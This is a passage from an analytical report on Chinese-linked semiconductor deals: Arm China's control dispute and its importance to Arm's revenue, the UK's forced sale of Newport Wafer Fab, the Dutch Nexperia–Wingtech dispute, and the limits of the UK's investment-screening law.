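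The settlement did not give the venture back to Arm. Chen came from SoftBank's investment business, while Liu was a vice dean at a Tsinghua University research institute in Shenzhen and had managed Chinese technology funds. The split between them looks like a compromise between the shareholders, and Liu became legal representative, the post that had made Wu so hard to remove. So "one executive" is the better answer for 2020 to 2022. Before and after that, a board controlled the venture, and Arm's side was a minority on it, as Arm had agreed in 2018.

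### Were Arm's designs stolen?

SemiAnalysis called the affair "the tech heist of the century", but the article reported Arm's statement that nobody had stolen its designs. Many readers took the phrase to mean that Wu had stolen them. An update four days later repeated that no designs were stolen and said that "heist" referred to the taking of control over the company.

The newsletter expressed alarm at a range of products that Arm China had announced under its own brand. They included processors for neural networks, security, camera images and video, developed by a research staff of more than 400 in China. Arm also made AI designs, so the products could compete with Arm's own. But the licence allows Arm China to develop such products because none of them is a microprocessor core, and the new managers kept the policy. The joint announcement of April 2022 said that Arm China would continue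 to develop its own IP.

There is no public evidence that the engineers copied Arm's designs or used its confidential documents, which would be a different matter. They had surely learned from years of working with Arm's technology, but Arm had accepted much of this transfer when it set up a Chinese company to sell and support its designs. Export controls also limited what the venture could receive. Arm's prospectus says that its fastest Neoverse data-centre processors need an export licence for China, and that it licensed less powerful ones there instead.

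Arm's denial deserves some weight, though not complete trust. In 2021 Arm was trying to complete its sale to Nvidia and had good reason to reassure the buyer. Two years later, when it had to warn investors about risks, Arm disclosed in its prospectus that Arm China had paid late and had failed to supply timely and accurate information. It mentioned theft or misuse of designs only as a possibility. Since Arm disclosed the late payments, it would probably also have disclosed any theft it knew about.

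But Arm might not have known. Arm China keeps important designs and customer data on its own computer systems, and Arm says that, beyond its audit rights, it cannot independently check how well the venture protects them.

### What Arm still has at stake

Arm now owns about 4.8% of Arm China, through a 10% non-voting stake in Acetone. Hopu owns about 35% and other Chinese investors own 17%, according to Arm's prospectus.

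Arm's income depends on Arm China far more than these holdings suggest. The venture was Arm's largest customer in the year to March 2023, accounting for 24% of revenue. In the year to March 2026 it brought in $791 million, up from $670 million the year before, but this was only about 16% of Arm's revenue because Arm had grown faster elsewhere. Arm's accounts show that the venture owed it $296 million at the end of that year, equal to more than four months of the venture's payments at that year's revenue rate. Arm had set aside $28 million in case some of the debt went unpaid, compared with $16 million a year earlier.

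Arm said in its 2023 prospectus that it believed the causes of its past trouble in getting information from the venture were gone, but it gave no assurance that the trouble would not return. The warning is reasonable, because the change of management left the venture's structure much as it was. Arm has no right to a seat on the venture's board. Its chief executive, Rene Haas, sat on the board in 2023 as an appointee of SoftBank. SoftBank's directors cannot alone pass decisions that need a supermajority or a unanimous vote. If another chief executive of the venture defied the board, Arm would again need the Chinese investors to support it and officials in Shenzhen to change the register.

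## Was Britain right to force the sale of Newport Wafer Fab?

Nexperia, the Dutch subsidiary of China's Wingtech, clearly controlled Newport Wafer Fab from July 2021. People disagree about whether ministers had good enough reasons to force it to sell, and events at Nexperia since 2025 have changed how that decision looks.

### From a 14% stake to an order to sell

On 5 July 2021 Nexperia bought the 86% of the factory it did not already own, for a reported £63 million. Nexperia (2022) described this as the rescue of an "investment-starved company". It said that it had repaid taxpayer loans and agreed to spend more than £80 million on equipment, and that the sellers had considered its offer the only viable one.

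Ron Black, the former chief executive of Imagination, told the Business and Trade Committee in May 2026 that a group had asked him to assemble a fund, and that they had put together £300 million to buy Newport. He most wanted to keep the expertise of about 200 people who knew how to run the plant in Britain. He is a well-informed critic of the Nexperia deal, but as a rival buyer he also stood to gain if ministers blocked it.

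According to Nexperia, the business department and the national security adviser each reviewed the purchase and found no substantive reason to stop it. The National Security and Investment Act then took effect on 4 January 2022. It lets ministers "call in" a deal for a formal security review even after it has closed, provided it closed on or after 12 November 2020. Ministers must normally act within six months of learning about a deal and within five years of its completion. For deals they already knew about when the Act took effect, the six months ran from that date, so they could still call in the Newport purchase in May 2022, ten months after it closed. Nexperia says it learned of the call-in from the press.

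On 16 November 2022 ministers ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the factory. Nexperia complained that three successive business secretaries had not answered its requests to talk.

### What ministers said they feared

The government gave its reasons in two short paragraphs of the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Publication of notice of Final Order* (2022). Ministers thought Newport might resume work on compound semiconductors, the alternative to silicon for high-power chips, and that the resulting know-how could "undermine UK capabilities". They also feared that the site would give Nexperia access to expertise in the South Wales cluster, and that Nexperia's presence might keep the cluster out of future projects relevant to national security.

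Ministers were worried about what the factory might do next and whom its staff might meet. They did not accuse Nexperia of taking anything or say that Newport held valuable secrets in 2022. Zach Meyers at the Centre for European Reform objected that the factory had no technology China lacked, which partly misses their point. His criticism of the delay was stronger, because Nexperia ran Newport for two years and eight months before a sale went through, long enough to learn from neighbouring companies if it wanted to.

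Nexperia had offered to stay out of the compound-semiconductor work that worried ministers, and to give the government direct control and a part in managing the site. Nexperia says officials never discussed the offer, visited Newport or spoke to the more than 500 people who worked there. The promise to avoid compound semiconductors, if kept, would have met ministers' concern about that work, but it would also have barred Britain's largest chip factory from a promising line of business. It would have done little for the cluster, because the other companies would still have had a Chinese-owned neighbour, which could make defence customers nervous. Ministers did not explain in the published order why they thought the offer inadequate.

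Ministers gave similarly brief reasons in November 2024, when they ordered a company owned by Chinese funds to sell its 80.2% of FTDI, a British chip designer. They cited risks to FTDI's technology and to critical infrastructure. The High Court found these reasons "largely formulaic" in July 2025 but upheld the order. Paul, Weiss' *UK court confirms high bar to challenging government’s FDI decisions* explains that the court gave great weight to the government's assessment of the risk.

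### The sale to Vishay

Nexperia promised to fight the order in court. In November 2023 it agreed to sell the factory to Vishay, an American maker of electronic components, for $177 million, but said it would continue to challenge the order (Nexperia, 2023). No ruling in its favour is known. The sale closed in March 2024 after the British government approved it, according to Semiconductor Today's *Vishay completes acquisition of Nexperia’s Newport Wafer Fab following UK Government approval* (2024).

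Nexperia had warned that the order put the jobs at Newport at risk, along with more than £100 million of public money. But the factory went to Vishay, a buyer with cash and plans for it. Vishay paid the equivalent of about £144 million, more than twice the £63 million Nexperia had reportedly paid. Nexperia had committed over £80 million to equipment, though, so it may have done little more than break even.

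Vishay wanted Newport partly for silicon carbide, a compound semiconductor used in power electronics. Compound Semiconductor's *Vishay acquires Newport Wafer Fab for $177M* reported that the purchase would speed up Vishay's silicon carbide plans. Ministers were therefore realistic to think that compound semiconductor work might return to the site. The plans also fit Meyers's suspicion that ministers had hoped all along to steer the factory towards compound semiconductors.

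### The Dutch dispute with Wingtech

The Newport order had consequences in the Netherlands. Van Gerven (2025) writes in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* that in late 2023 Nexperia's managers asked the Dutch economy ministry to help them win recognition as a Dutch chip company. Western governments had questioned Nexperia's Chinese ownership several times, and Britain had just forced it to sell the Newport factory. Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive, who also controlled Wingtech, resisted the changes that recognition required.

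On 29 September 2025 it became clear that new American export rules would restrict Nexperia as well as Wingtech. The next day, the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which nobody had used since 1952, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). His order let him block company decisions that could damage Nexperia's production or know-how, but it did not let him run the company.

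The Dutch economy minister set out his allegations that November in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). He wrote that Zhang had been improperly moving equipment, money, technology and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang controlled and largely owned, outside the Nexperia group. He also wrote that there were plans to close or shrink the European factories and research sites once enough had been transferred. Bloomberg's *Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure* (2025) cited unnamed people close to the matter, who said that Zhang meant to ship machines from sites in Germany and the UK and to transfer patents to China.

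Some of Zhang's fellow directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, the Amsterdam court that deals with disputes inside companies. The judges suspended Zhang, appointed a director with a casting vote and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. Wingtech still owned the company but had lost practical control. Wingtech complained that the judges had first ruled in a single day without hearing its side. Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle* reported that it appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court.

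On 4 October the Chinese government restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to Asia to be cut into chips, packaged and tested. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* reported that, according to the head of Nexperia's Chinese business, about 70% of the company's shipments came from one plant in Dongguan before the dispute. Customers ran short of chips and some halted production. After China began allowing exports again, the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, although Nexperia must still tell him about transfers of equipment or knowledge between its sites. The Dutch cabinet has since left the dispute to the companies and the courts, Techzine's *Nexperia denies that it intends to harm Wingtech shareholders* reported, though a national financing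 institution lent Nexperia $60 million in early 2026.

In February 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered a full investigation. Its summary, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, is more cautious than the minister's letter. The judges found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest without due care. They also saw indications that Zhang, facing sanctions, had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues, cut back the powers of European managers and stopped honouring agreements with the economy ministry. The court can decide whether this was mismanagement only after the investigators report. The judges took no view on the minister's order.

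Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries in late 2025, much as Arm had lost control of its Chinese venture. It booked $1.18 billion of one-off losses that year, though its revenue held at about $2.04 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). It is suing Wingtech, its own Chinese unit and Zhang for an estimated $2 billion, while Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan in China from Nexperia and three of its managers, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

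On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber forbade Wingtech to obstruct Nexperia's business or the court-appointed officials' search for new investors. The maximum fines are €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says the officials want to take its property by leaving it only Nexperia's Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest. The officials deny that they are preparing to sell a majority stake or divide the company. Wingtech told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that it would appeal and that the ruling had no force in China (*Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026).

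### Does the dispute vindicate the Newport order?

The Dutch findings matter most for the promises Nexperia offered in 2022, which British ministers would have had to trust Zhang's company to keep for years. If the investigators confirm that he abandoned agreements with the Dutch ministry once sanctions loomed, his company's promises about Newport would have given Britain little protection. Ministers could not have known this at the time, though Nexperia's former chief executive, Frans Scheper, has said he warned the Dutch government in 2019 that Zhang intended to move knowledge and technology to China (Business Standard, 2025, relaying a *New York Times* report).

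The sale also spared Newport a supply crisis. If Nexperia had kept the factory, its owner in October 2025 would have been a company cut off from its main packaging plant. Black told MPs he had predicted that chips would be used to stop the car industry. But ministers did not mention supply in the order, so this benefit was at least partly luck.

The Dutch dispute arguably proves less than this. The judges connected Zhang's change of strategy with the threat of sanctions, so he might have behaved differently at Newport without that threat. Western restrictions, including the Newport order, may even have encouraged him to move assets out of Europe. No Dutch court or government statement alleges that Nexperia took know-how from Newport or its neighbours. Sam Goodman of the China Strategic Risks Institute, a research group, told the Business and Trade Committee that the Dutch government had accused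 Wingtech of transferring technology from Nexperia's factory in Manchester. The minister's November letter, however, does not mention Manchester, and it describes the recipient as Zhang's own company.

That detail also makes the affair harder to explain as Chinese state strategy. A chief executive who moves assets to a company he largely owns may be acting for Beijing, for himself or for both, and the Dutch judges were concerned with his conflict of interest. The Chinese government's involvement is clear only from 4 October 2025, when it restricted the exports.

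On the evidence available in 2022, ministers should at least have discussed Nexperia's offer before rejecting it. The sale still looks like the right result, mostly because of what has since emerged about the owner and only to a small degree because of the dangers ministers named.

### Would the Act stop another Imagination?

The Act cannot undo the purchase of Imagination itself, which closed three years before the earliest date the Act covers. It also does not cover Wingtech's acquisition of Nexperia's Manchester factory, because Wingtech had taken control of Nexperia by 2020. Goodman warned MPs that the five-year limit excludes other deals that may later look dangerous, and pointed out that New Zealand's screening law has no such limit.

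Ministers would have much more power over a similar deal today. Buyers of companies in sensitive sectors now need approval before they complete the purchase. The Act also covers deals that give a buyer material influence over a company's policy, so ministers could probably review an attempt like China Reform's to put four directors on Imagination's board. They can also review the acquisition of assets, including designs and know-how, and this could cover a technology licence. But nobody has to notify the government when they acquire assets, so an official would first have to notice the deal.

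Black doubts that anyone would. He told MPs that the new rules were "quite good" but that in his experience follow-up was "pretty much non-existent". His experience at Imagination dates from before the Act, when officials had weaker powers, so it is limited evidence of how they use their present ones. He also described a way around the rules that would work today. One company licenses a graphics design to a customer for consumer products, and a separate company sells design services to the same customer to adapt it for military surveillance. An official might approve either deal alone, although together they give the customer military technology. Black would prefer a legal test based on what the parties intended.

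Aline Doussin, a trade lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told the same hearing that almost half of French clearances carry conditions, compared with 4% or 5% in Britain, though she was unsure of the British figure. It is probably too high, because British ministers can impose conditions only on deals they have called in. Figures that Paul, Weiss collected for the year to March 2025 show 56 call-ins and 1,143 notifications, a ratio of 4.9%. Doussin may have been remembering the share of deals called in.

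Imposing conditions on a low share of deals does not necessarily mean that Britain is lax, because most of those notifications come from buyers who raise no concerns. Chinese-linked buyers made only 2% of the notifications but accounted for 32% of the call-ins, and 39% of their call-ins ended in a final order or a withdrawal. Copying France would also give officials more promises to monitor, which Black thinks they do badly. A forced sale like Newport's avoids that problem because the government does not have to monitor the former owner.

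Britain could still miss information that its allies have. When Imagination was sold, American officials had already blocked Canyon Bridge's previous bid, and Black understood that they had made their concerns clear to London. EU governments have a formal procedure for commenting on one another's cases, but Britain lost access to it when it left the EU, and Doussin told MPs that the law provides no formal replacement.
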